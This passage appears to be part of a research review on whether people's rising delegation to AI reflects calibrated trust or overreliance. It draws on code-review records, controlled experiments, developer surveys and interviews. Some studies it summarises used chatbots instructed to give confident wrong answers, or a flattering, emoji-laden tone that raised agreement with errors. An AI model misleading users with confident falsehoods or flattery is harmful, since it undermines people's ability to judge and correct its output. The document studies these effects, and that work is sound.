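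A better argument for overreliance is that approval depended on how many agent changes a person had reviewed, and hardly at all on the date. If improvements in the agents had caused the shift, the date should have mattered more. But the two factors are hard to separate, because each person's review count rises with the date, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews. Even if experience caused the shift, reviewers may have started out too suspicious and learned from good results.

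*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same data, weakens the case for habit. It examined the comments that reviewers did write, measuring how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the comments contained, how often they mentioned specific code and whether they suggested a change. None of these measures declined steadily with experience, and the average comment stayed about as long. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the quality stayed roughly the same. This doesn't rule out careless approval, because someone who approves a change without reading it usually leaves no comment to analyse.

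*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend over a longer period. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the rate for changes written by people. Programmers seem to have accepted a lot of unchecked work at first and then become more careful.

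Both trends could be real, because more changes may get a review while experienced reviewers spend less effort on each. The fall in unreviewed changes partly overlaps with the drop in directive use on Claude.ai between August and November 2025. This is consistent with people learning to delegate more carefully, but the two sets of records cover different people doing different work.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that results like these can depend on definitions. In 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it, while in 21.5% of changes written by people, only the author examined the code. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if the developer who asked for them counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author.

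The choice of projects matters just as much. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes had no recorded review. But in projects with changes by both agents and people, 29% of the agents' changes and 35% of the people's had no recorded review. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the changes in each group.

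In those reviews, about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on changes by people. The reviewer may have read the code carefully before giving such an instruction, or may just be passing on an automatic error message. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Zhong and colleagues in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on code written by people. This could mean that they were more careful or that the code had more problems.

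The records also miss checks that people don't write down. Duma and colleagues had to count every change without comments as unreviewed, even though some project maintainers may have read all the code, found nothing wrong and accepted it.

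## Controlled experiments on accepting wrong AI output

In an experiment, researchers can measure what share of AI errors people catch because they chose or planted the wrong answers. With usage records, they can do this only if someone knows which outputs were wrong. Experimenters can also give similar people better or worse AI, or more or less reason to check it, and see how their behaviour changes.

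### When failures are rare

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not remove complacency. If chatbots have the same effect, people won't necessarily learn to check the output enough just by using them longer.

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared how much people checked an automated aid's diagnoses with how much checking was needed. Their 24 participants ran a simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, the aid diagnosed it, and participants could look up readings to verify the diagnosis. They looked up fewer readings than full verification required. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked especially little, although not everyone who checked too little made that mistake.

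Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more than the others, but still not enough. This supports the overreliance reading, particularly the version in which people misjudge the error rate, because seeing a few failures would change little if they already knew how often to expect them. However, full verification is a demanding standard, and a rational operator with other work to do might settle for less.

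A more reliable model gives its users fewer failures to learn from, and rare errors are also harder to spot. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did. They stopped searching sooner when they seldom found anything.

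The total number of misses still fell. In 1,000 pictures, missing 7% of 500 tools means 35 misses, while missing 30% of 10 tools means 3. When errors are rarer, people can catch a smaller share of them and still miss fewer overall.

If reading AI output works the same way, a check catches a smaller share of errors as the model improves, so checking is less worthwhile than the simple checking rule implies. In the earlier example, a 6-minute check that catches 80% of errors is worthwhile when the error rate is above 12.5%, so a user facing a 13% error rate should check. If the check catches only 70% of errors, the threshold rises to 14.3%, and the same user should stop checking.

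### Better AI, less effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and gave some of the recruiters AI recommendations of randomly varied quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically, and judged applications less accurately than recruiters with the weaker AI. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters.

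This is the strongest of the older results for the overreliance reading, because it shows that better AI can cause people to cut their effort so much that the final work gets worse. However, the recruiters saved time, which may have mattered more to them than some extra errors, though an employer who wanted the best candidates would have been worse off. The result is therefore consistent with recruiters misjudging the AI, but also with recruiters judging it well and having little to lose from a bad choice.

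*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) gives more support to the calibrated-trust reading. In five studies, 731 participants looked for a maze's exit with suggestions from a simulated AI. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's explanation made checking easier, and when a correct answer earned them more money.

People who follow AI out of blind habit should not respond to how much effort a check takes. These participants did respond, so at least some of what researchers count as overreliance is a decision about effort. But someone can check more when the reward rises and still check far too little.

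A recent fact-checking experiment also shows how much ease of access matters. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on claims, with the underlying documents one click away on the same screen. Participants named the documents as their most useful source whether the AI was right or wrong, but used them less when the AI also explained its verdict in ordinary language. In an earlier study cited in the paper, the evidence was on other websites, behind links, and people clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time.

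Warren and colleagues had to change their task to get people to pay attention to the AI. In trial sessions without a time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the system's verdict. The final version limited people to five minutes per claim and asked them whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. An experimenter's choices about time and layout can evidently make similar people careful or careless.

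### Following right and wrong answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) examined how well people can tell a model's wrong answers from its right ones, using real errors by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. They selected the questions on which the model was least confident from existing tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. The model got 76 of the 122 questions in the main comparison wrong (62%).

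Forty-six people recruited online saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. This 16-point gap shows only a small ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones. When they adopted a suggestion, the model was right 43% of the time, compared with the 38% expected if they had adopted suggestions at random.

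The 61% overstates how often people accepted a wrong answer. Participants who adopted a suggestion when the model was wrong still got 22% of those questions right, presumably because its second suggestion was sometimes correct. They accepted a wrong answer in about 48% of the cases where the model was wrong.

It is also unclear whether they relied on the model too much. On these questions, the model alone scored 37.7%, people without help scored 28.4%, and people who saw its suggestions scored 38.3%. Someone who couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would have scored highest by following it every time. Even when the model was wrong, seeing its suggestions did not measurably lower people's scores. They scored 24.6% on those questions, compared with 19.3% for people without help.

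Participants lost the benefit of accepting the model's answers only when they were right. Someone who took the model's answer whenever it was right and did as well as an unaided person on the rest would have scored about 50%. Rejecting wrong suggestions was not enough to reach that score, because the person still had to find the right answer. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time.

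In Xu and colleagues' study, the suggestions misled most people on 15 questions that most unaided people answered correctly. On 20 others, one of the suggestions was right but most people didn't use it, often because they had already made up their minds from their first reading.

In three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that wrong AI answers did harm. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning, and distinguish it from deliberately handing over a step, as people do with a calculator.

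The questions came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that comes to mind first is usually wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people think of 10.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer about half the time and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident justification, the rest of the time. People working alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was instructed to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was instructed to give the wrong one.

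People opened the chat on 53% of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates how often the chatbot misled them, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better guide. If all of it came from the questions on which people opened the chat, accuracy on those questions fell by about 27 points.

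The table compares how selectively people followed the AI. For Shaw and Nave's experiments, the last column assumes that half of the chatbot's answers were right.

| Experiment | Followed when AI was right | Followed when AI was wrong | AI right, among followed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 54% |
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 52% |
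| Shaw and Nave, second experiment, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | 48% |
| Xu and colleagues | 77.0% | 61.0% | 43%, compared with 38% at random |

Selectivity was poor in both middle rows, and the difference between them may be chance, because Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the 30-second limit made people less selective.

In the first experiment, a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised people's average score from 46% to 51%. The chatbot was slightly more accurate than they were, so it made some sense to prefer its answer to a first guess. Shaw and Nave point out that surrender is not inherently irrational.

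But people can check these answers in seconds. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two cost $1.20 together. When half the answers are wrong and checking is this quick, checking is worthwhile under the checking rule unless the stakes are close to zero. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77%, compared with 65% for people alone), and their confidence did not fall reliably as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. This looks like overreliance on AI in a task that is easy to check.

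The third experiment added performance incentives and told people after each question whether they had been right. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they then overrode wrong advice far more often, but Shaw and Nave report that wrong AI answers still lowered accuracy. So part of the surrender came from having little reason to check, as in Vasconcelos's maze experiments, but part of it persisted despite the incentives and feedback.

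### Physicians with flawed advice

A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested doctors who had learned about the weaknesses of language models. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers gave one group suggestions without errors and inserted clinically significant mistakes into some of the other group's suggestions.

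In *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar (2025) registered a plan for the trial in which reviewers would score the physicians' reasoning without knowing which suggestions the physicians had seen. According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9%, and those given flawed suggestions scored 14 points lower. The physicians given flawed suggestions also named the correct diagnosis as their first choice less often, by 18.3 points.

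Both groups in the trial had AI, and no group of physicians worked alone. AI-Rx calls the 14-point gap a reduction from AI exposure, but part of it may come from good suggestions raising one group's scores. If physicians alone would have scored 75%, to use an invented number, good suggestions would have raised scores by about 10 points and flawed ones would have lowered them by only 4.

The trial shows that planted mistakes could still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also can't show that the physicians checked less than they should have. A doctor who looks for a subtle error in a plausible diagnosis may still miss it, and the scores alone don't distinguish that doctor from one who never looked.

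### Who decides to check

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) recorded how people checked a chatbot's answers. In the study, 199 people answered six factual multiple-choice questions. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of these answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to open a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

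Most people either always checked or never did. Eighty-two opened at least one page from a source other than AI on every question, 63 did so on none, and 54 did so on some. Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, which helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

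This pattern looks like habit, and Yazan and colleagues conclude that checking depends mainly on the user. But the checking rule also predicts that a person will check all six questions or none if they look equally hard and important. Trust predicted who checked, and this result is more telling. All participants faced the same error rate, so people who expected very different rates can't all have been right.

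Opening more ordinary web pages did not predict higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues had chosen wrong answers that also turn up in search results, such as Venezuela for the South American country with the most plant species after Brazil, so a hasty search could confirm the chatbot's mistake. People who tended to consult other AI sources scored higher, but they may also have differed in other ways.

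Participants whose chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis agreed with its wrong answers more often. A friendly tone is no evidence of accuracy, so this extra agreement is hard to explain as calibrated trust. There was also underreliance, as people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot often rejected its correct answer.

### How beliefs follow experience

Reduced checking is easier to defend if people adjust their expectations correctly as a model improves. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured that adjustment in 240 people. The AI was a script that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures.

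Each person did ten trials of each task, in random order. On every trial, they chose whether to answer alone or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a current estimate m, the correct step after the t-th outcome is

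(f − m)/(n + t),

where f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and n is the number of past outcomes that the person's initial belief is worth.

For example, suppose someone starts out believing that the AI is right 80% of the time and gives that belief the weight of five past outcomes. After one wrong answer, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate by 13 points, to 67%. Participants moved in the right direction, but on average only 52% as far as they should have. At that rate, this person would lower their estimate to about 73%. After three right answers and seven wrong ones, the correct estimate would be 47%, but theirs would still be about 63%.

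Beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over between tasks. People who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with one about 3 points higher, even though the AI's accuracy in the first task had no bearing on its accuracy in the second. People who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often.

Slow adjustment of trust could support either reading of the 2025 rise. When a model improves, people who adjust slowly trust it too little at first, so growing delegation may be people catching up with the improvement. This would fit the smooth growth in Claude Code's longest turns. But if a model gets worse, or people start using it for work it does badly, slow adjustment leaves them trusting it too much.

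Carryover is more worrying for users of a general-purpose chatbot. The experiment suggests that if a chatbot's success with code raised a user's estimate of its coding accuracy by 30 points, their initial estimate of its accuracy on legal citations might rise by about 9 points, even if it was no better at citations than before.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Most of these experiments had error rates far above those in everyday use. The chatbots in Shaw and Nave's and Yazan and colleagues' experiments were wrong about half the time, whereas OpenAI found factual errors in 4.8% of GPT-5's responses when it reasoned at length on typical prompts. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had got wrong, but newer chatbots could answer most of them, so the team had to write harder questions.

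Participants brought expectations from ordinary use into the experiments, and nobody warned them that the AI would be wrong unusually often. Accepting its answers can look careless in that setting but be sensible when the AI is more reliable. If Shaw and Nave's chatbot had been right 95% of the time and people had followed it in the same way, they would have scored about 69%, compared with 46% without it.

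The high error rates may also make people look more careful than they are. Someone who meets a wrong answer every other question has many chances to become suspicious. If errors in AI output are like the tools in Wolfe's pictures, people will miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Lab experiments can therefore overstate how irrational people's trust is and understate the share of errors they miss at work.

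The stakes were low. Yazan's participants earned about £12.50 an hour plus £0.10 for each correct answer, a bonus worth about 29 seconds of their time. Even perfect checking would have gained them the bonus on only half the questions, so on money alone each check was worth about 14 seconds. By that standard, the 82 people who looked elsewhere every time may have checked too much. They may have cared about being right, or worried that a careless answer would lose them their pay. The physicians' cases were fictitious, so mistakes could not harm patients. Higher stakes should lead to more checking, as incentives did in Shaw and Nave's study, but none of these experiments shows how much more a doctor would check with a real patient.

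The researchers also chose the tasks. Outside the laboratory, a programmer can give Claude a job they understand and test the result. Xu's participants got questions from fields they had often never studied, including some that only specialists could answer. They accepted wrong suggestions partly because they had no better answer. Their situation was closer to that of someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar area of law than to that of an accountant delegating a familiar spreadsheet.

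The errors were also unusually tempting. Shaw and Nave used intuitive but wrong answers, and Yazan and colleagues used popular misconceptions. Real models make some errors like these, but they also make obvious ones.

Finally, seven questions without feedback gave people too little chance to discover that the chatbot was wrong half the time, especially if they had used a reliable one for a year. Biswas's participants had better evidence than most real users because they saw the right answer after every trial, including when they had missed an error. But real users have months to learn and can compare experiences with colleagues.

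### Why an experiment can't show growth

These limits make it uncertain how large overreliance is in practice, but not whether it exists. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted wrong answers they could have checked in seconds, and Yazan's participants agreed with a mistake more readily when it came with emojis. These experiments don't show whether overreliance grew between late 2024 and August 2025, because none tested comparable people on the same task at both times. Xu's data come from November 2025 to February 2026, after the rise in directive use.

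Comparing different experiments doesn't fill the gap. Shaw and Nave's participants followed 80% of wrong answers, and Xu's participants adopted suggestions in 61% of the cases where the model was wrong. The difference could come from the questions, the people, the number of suggestions on the screen, or from Shaw and Nave counting only cases in which people had opened the chat.

Even if an experiment were repeated exactly, a rise in the share of planted errors people accepted would not prove growing overreliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this share rose from 60% in 2024 to 80% in 2025, while the error rate of the models people used every day fell from 20% to 5%. People with well-calibrated habits would also have checked less, and they would have brought those habits into the laboratory. A constant 60% could hide growing overreliance if people had started to use AI for work in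 which mistakes do more damage.

Dell'Acqua's experiment avoids part of this difficulty because it varied the AI's quality and kept the task the same. It shows that better AI can *cause* people to check so little that the final work suffers. To apply that result to Claude users in 2025, we would need to know how much better Claude became at the tasks they delegated, how much less they checked as a result, and whether they had been checking too much before.

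## Surveys and interviews on trust and checking

Some surveys asked people similar questions before and after directive use rose, which none of the experiments did. They also cover people's real work instead of invented tasks. However, they record only what people say about their trust and checking, which can differ from what they do.

### Confidence and critical thinking

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work about 936 tasks they had done with it. Participants reported whether they had thought critically about each task, how much effort this took, and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves.

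Calibrated trust and overreliance could each explain why people who are more confident in AI think less about its output. If they are confident in AI on tasks where it rarely makes mistakes, they have good reason to think less about its output. If their confidence comes from fluent prose or from the AI's success at other work, they are probably checking too little. Lee and colleagues used participants' own accounts and did not grade the outputs, so their survey can't distinguish between these cases.

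The link with self-confidence is just as ambiguous. Experts gain more from checking, so a well-calibrated expert may check more than a well-calibrated novice who uses the same model. But novices may also skip checks because they don't know what could be wrong, and the survey results would look the same either way.

### Trust fell as use rose

The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 66% used AI regularly and 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries they had also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen and worry had risen as more people used AI.

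Two-thirds of surveyed employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This could be overreliance, or they may have skipped checking something minor, such as a two-line email. The survey was done around the time of Anthropic's first sample of conversations, so it covers the start of the rise in directive use and can't show what changed during it.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, runs a yearly survey that comes closer to covering the rise in directive use. The 2025 edition ran from 29 May to 23 June and drew 49,009 responses (ADTmag, 2026). It ended about two months before Anthropic's August sample.

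| Stack Overflow respondents who | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | 83% |
| View AI tools favourably | 72.0% | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| View AI tools unfavourably | 6.4% | 20.4% | 21.5% |
| Trust the accuracy of AI output | 43% | 33% | Different question |

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) provides the figures for use and attitudes in the first two years, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* provides those for trust. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that 46% of developers actively distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025.

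Some of the fall in trust may come from a change in the questionnaire. Stack Overflow notes that the neutral option it added in 2025 redistributed the answers. Among people learning to code, the share who "somewhat" trusted AI fell from 44.9% to 31.3%, while the share who highly trusted it rose from 4.2% to 6.1%. A new middle option would produce this pattern if it mainly attracted people with mild views.

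The change in attitudes is harder to explain this way. In both years, about a fifth of respondents were neither favourable nor unfavourable, yet the unfavourable share more than tripled. Developers do seem to have become more critical of AI tools, though possibly for reasons other than errors.

New users could also have lowered average trust without anyone changing their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the 62 in every 100 developers who used AI in 2024 trusted it, and that 2 of the 17 who started using it by 2025 trusted it. Trust among users would fall from 50% to 42%, even if every earlier user felt the same as before.

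If trust really did fall, these developers don't fit Anthropic's suggestion that people delegated more because they trusted Claude more. They could still be well calibrated, because people who trust AI less in general can delegate more once they learn which tasks it does well. Delegation can also grow when checking gets easier, for example when a programmer has better automated tests.

Falling trust also somewhat weakens the overreliance reading, at least where it assumes that people overestimate AI's accuracy, because those people should say they trust it. But people who are short of time, follow colleagues' habits or leave others to bear the losses may distrust AI and still use its output unchecked. Among them, low trust combined with heavy use would be a warning sign. To know whether there are many such people, we would need to know how much these developers checked.

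Developers are also only a rough guide to Claude.ai users. In 2025, 82% of respondents who used ready-made AI assistants used ChatGPT, and 41% used Claude Code.

### What developers meant by trust in 2026

In the next edition, Stack Overflow replaced the general trust scale with statements about when people trust AI. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives the answers of 14,304 people:

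| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up four of these answers to conclude that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". This comparison is not valid, because a developer who tests everything AI writes could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind. The share who trust AI would be 23% if it included only people who trust it for many tasks, or 6.6% if it included only those who trust it with important decisions. The 2025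 figure is also uncertain, since The Decoder put it at 33%.

The new question is more useful than the old one for judging calibration because it covers conditions that matter under the checking rule. About 81% of respondents said they limited their trust in AI according to how easy the output was to verify, how risky the task was or how important the decision was. Well-calibrated users would give answers like these. But people can trust an output because it is easy to verify and still not verify it, so the 48% may include people who rarely check.

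Developers' reported uses of AI also suggest some care. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% used it to generate code in areas they knew well and 61% for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on. People are more likely to spot mistakes in familiar code, and a mistake there often does less damage before release than it would in production.

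Ardan Labs, a software training and consulting company, reports in *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) that about 75% of respondents found AI useful for implementation. For communication, 46% neither used it nor planned to. The company points out that developers can run and test code, while communication involves more subjective judgments. However, some developers may prefer to write their own messages.

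In the 2026 survey, 93% of respondents considered it at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources. This is weak evidence that people read the sources, because people seldom clicked on them in the earlier fact-checking study that Warren and colleagues cite.

Stack Overflow also found that 16% of respondents were visiting its site more often to check the sources of AI answers, a smaller share than the year before. Respondents may have checked elsewhere instead. The company has a commercial interest in this subject, because it sells its store of technical answers as verified knowledge that can make AI more trustworthy. But it publishes individual responses, so outsiders can redo its calculations.

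The sample may be changing too. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that respondents volunteer and that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Many developers now visit the site less because they ask AI instead, and responses fell from 49,009 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026. If the heaviest AI users are the most likely to have stopped visiting, the survey will make developers look more sceptical than they are.

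### What heavy delegators believe

Anthropic's Economic Index Survey has an advantage over the others because it links people's answers to records of how they use Claude. Anthropic launched the survey in April 2026 and matched the answers to usage from mid-May to early June, sampling up to 20 sessions per person. It excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which left about 9,700 people, and calculated the share of each person's sessions that were automated.

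Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. People with a higher share of automated sessions gave higher estimates. Anthropic suggests that people who hand over whole tasks may learn from experience what AI can complete, or that people who already believe AI can do their work may be more willing to hand it over.

Whether the first explanation describes calibrated trust depends on what delegators notice. Someone who asks Claude for a market analysis and gets a complete report learns that Claude can produce one, but not whether the figures are right unless they check some of them. Under the second explanation, the belief comes first and could be accurate or badly inflated. We can't tell from either explanation whether heavy delegators overestimate Claude.

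Respondents' estimates were higher than the share of tasks that Anthropic had seen people in their occupations do with Claude. Claude may be able to do work that people haven't given it, so this gap doesn't show overconfidence. A better test would compare each person's estimate with how often Claude gets that person's tasks right.

People with at least 15 years of work experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than people in their first year of work did, by about 10 percentage points. The experienced workers may notice errors that beginners miss. Their jobs may also require more judgment and awareness of context, which respondents most often said AI lacks when they named tasks they thought it would never do.

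People who delegated more were also more optimistic about how AI would affect their work over the next year. The link was strongest for pay and the ability to find a job, and it changed little when Anthropic adjusted for how long people had used Claude.ai. Enthusiasm might still explain both, because how long someone has used Claude is only a rough measure of it.

Overall, 68% of people said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as everyone else. This doesn't support the fear that people who hand over whole tasks stop learning. But Anthropic cautions that these are self-assessments and that skills can erode even when people report learning more. A programmer might learn a lot about managing AI agents but get worse at finding bugs, the skill they need to supervise those agents.

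The sampling also makes it harder to detect a weak link between delegation and learning. If 40% of someone's sessions are automated, a random sample of 20 sessions estimates that share with a standard error of 11 percentage points, and a sample of five with 22. Errors like these make real relationships look weaker, so the links with optimism and perceived capability may be stronger than they appear, and a small decline in learning among heavy delegators could go undetected.

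The survey includes only fairly frequent users, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. It also covers a single period, long after directive use rose, so it can't show whether people came to think more highly of Claude as they delegated more.

### What engineers and teachers hand over

Surveys and interviews about particular jobs show more clearly how people decide what to check. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. Most said they would not be comfortable using AI-generated code in production without human review. But about half said they often or very often turned to AI before other resources, such as documentation or colleagues. Senior engineers did so less than the others.

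De Souza Santos and colleagues treat this preference for asking AI first as a pattern consistent with overreliance. That goes too far if engineers check the answers, because asking AI first may just be quicker. But engineers also learn from documentation and colleagues when an AI answer is wrong. If they consult these sources only when AI is unavailable, as some participants described, they lose a check even if they still read all the code.

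The answers about review are also about what people would be comfortable with, which may differ from what they do under pressure. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 projects often accepted agent-written changes that no person had reviewed, though those programmers were not the ones surveyed here.

For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and a student in Punjab, Pakistan. Nine of the teachers accepted AI drafts or more substantial help with lesson plans, but none let AI draft the learning objectives. Farooq and colleagues conclude that teachers delegate work when they can compare the result with an outside standard, such as a textbook or marking scheme.

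One teacher used AI to generate a 12-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI for tests and checked each one against the book. Delegating was still worthwhile because he could easily find the bad questions.

Checking was harder when teachers didn't know the subject. One teacher's lesson on an unfamiliar topic failed twice with AI support and worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook. The teacher now reads the textbook before using AI.

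Time pressure also mattered. A government-school teacher with classes of 50 to 70 pupils said non-teaching duties, such as polio campaigns and elections, could take up a month of lessons. The teacher expected colleagues returning to the backlog to stop thinking about the effects of using AI: "We won't even consider whether the effect is negative or positive." Under the checking rule, busier teachers have reason to check less because each minute is worth more to them. But if a bad lesson mostly harms the pupils, teachers may check less than they should.

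Several teachers in government schools would not let AI mark quizzes, even though answer keys made the marking easy to check, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own effort. If such expectations weaken, delegation could grow quickly without any change in how much people trust AI or how accurate it is.

Farooq and colleagues interviewed 13 teachers about their own practice but did not watch them work. The interviews are more useful for understanding why people delegate to AI than for estimating how many check its output.

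For some work, checking AI output takes as much time as delegating saves. Concerns about trust and reliability came up in 79% of Anthropic's interviews with scientists, according to Winsome Marketing. A mathematician said that after verifying AI output, "it basically ends up being the same time". The scientists mostly kept AI to tasks such as literature reviews and coding. This seems sensible when AI output is hard to check and often wrong.

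### What people can't report

Surveys can measure how much people think they check, but not what share of the errors they catch, because people can't report errors they missed. A lawyer who skims a contract and finds nothing wrong will probably say they checked it, whether it contained no errors or five.

People may also misjudge their own vigilance, as in the complacency experiment that Lee and See cite. Even answers that look precise can be guesses. Anthropic employees estimated that they used Claude in 60% of their work, but few people keep the records needed to measure this.

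Most surveys use vaguer scales. DORA's *Survey Questions*, part of Google's research on software teams, asks developers how much they trusted the quality of AI-generated code in the last three months, with answers from "Not at all" to "A great deal". A developer who finds that AI code usually works after a few repairs might choose "A lot", but so might one who uses it without checking it.

"Sometimes" and "often" cause the same problem. In the survey by de Souza Santos and colleagues, more than half of participants chose "often" or "very often" for most of the questions about behaviour associated with addiction, such as feeling restless without AI. But when asked to describe a day without AI, 35 of the 119 said it would make little or no difference, and few described strong emotions. These written answers suggest that participants used "often" to mean something milder than it sounds.

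The meaning of "often" can also shift as people use AI more. Suppose a developer used AI 5 times a day in 2024 and checked 4 of the outputs, but in 2026 uses it 50 times a day and checks 20. In both years, they could truthfully say that they "often" check. They now check five times as many outputs, but the share they check has fallen from 80% to 40%, and the number they leave unchecked has risen from 1 a day to 30.

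## Data that would tell the two readings apart

To separate calibrated trust from overreliance, researchers need to know how good the AI's work was and what people did to check it. Six kinds of study could help, some using records companies already keep and others requiring an experiment.

### Joining errors to checks

The most direct study would take a random sample of delegated tasks, have experts grade every output, and record whether the user had checked it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two teams each delegate 1,000 tasks to Claude:

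| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Outputs checked | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong outputs checked | 70 | 30 |
| Right outputs checked | 230 | 270 |
| Wrong outputs left unchecked | 30 | 70 |

Team A and Team B have the same directive share, error rate and checking rate. But Team A checks 70% of its wrong outputs and 26% of its right ones, while Team B checks 30% of each, as it would if it picked outputs at random. If every check finds the error, 30 of every 100 errors get past Team A and 70 of every 100 get past Team B.

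Team B isn't necessarily careless. If its wrong outputs looked exactly like its right ones, it could not have chosen better which ones to check, and random spot checks would still have shown it how often Claude fails. It may also have checked the 300 tasks where an error would do the most damage. Researchers would need to record the stakes of each task and find out whether anything indicated which outputs were wrong. They could show the outputs to other people with the same information as the team and ask them to guess which are wrong.

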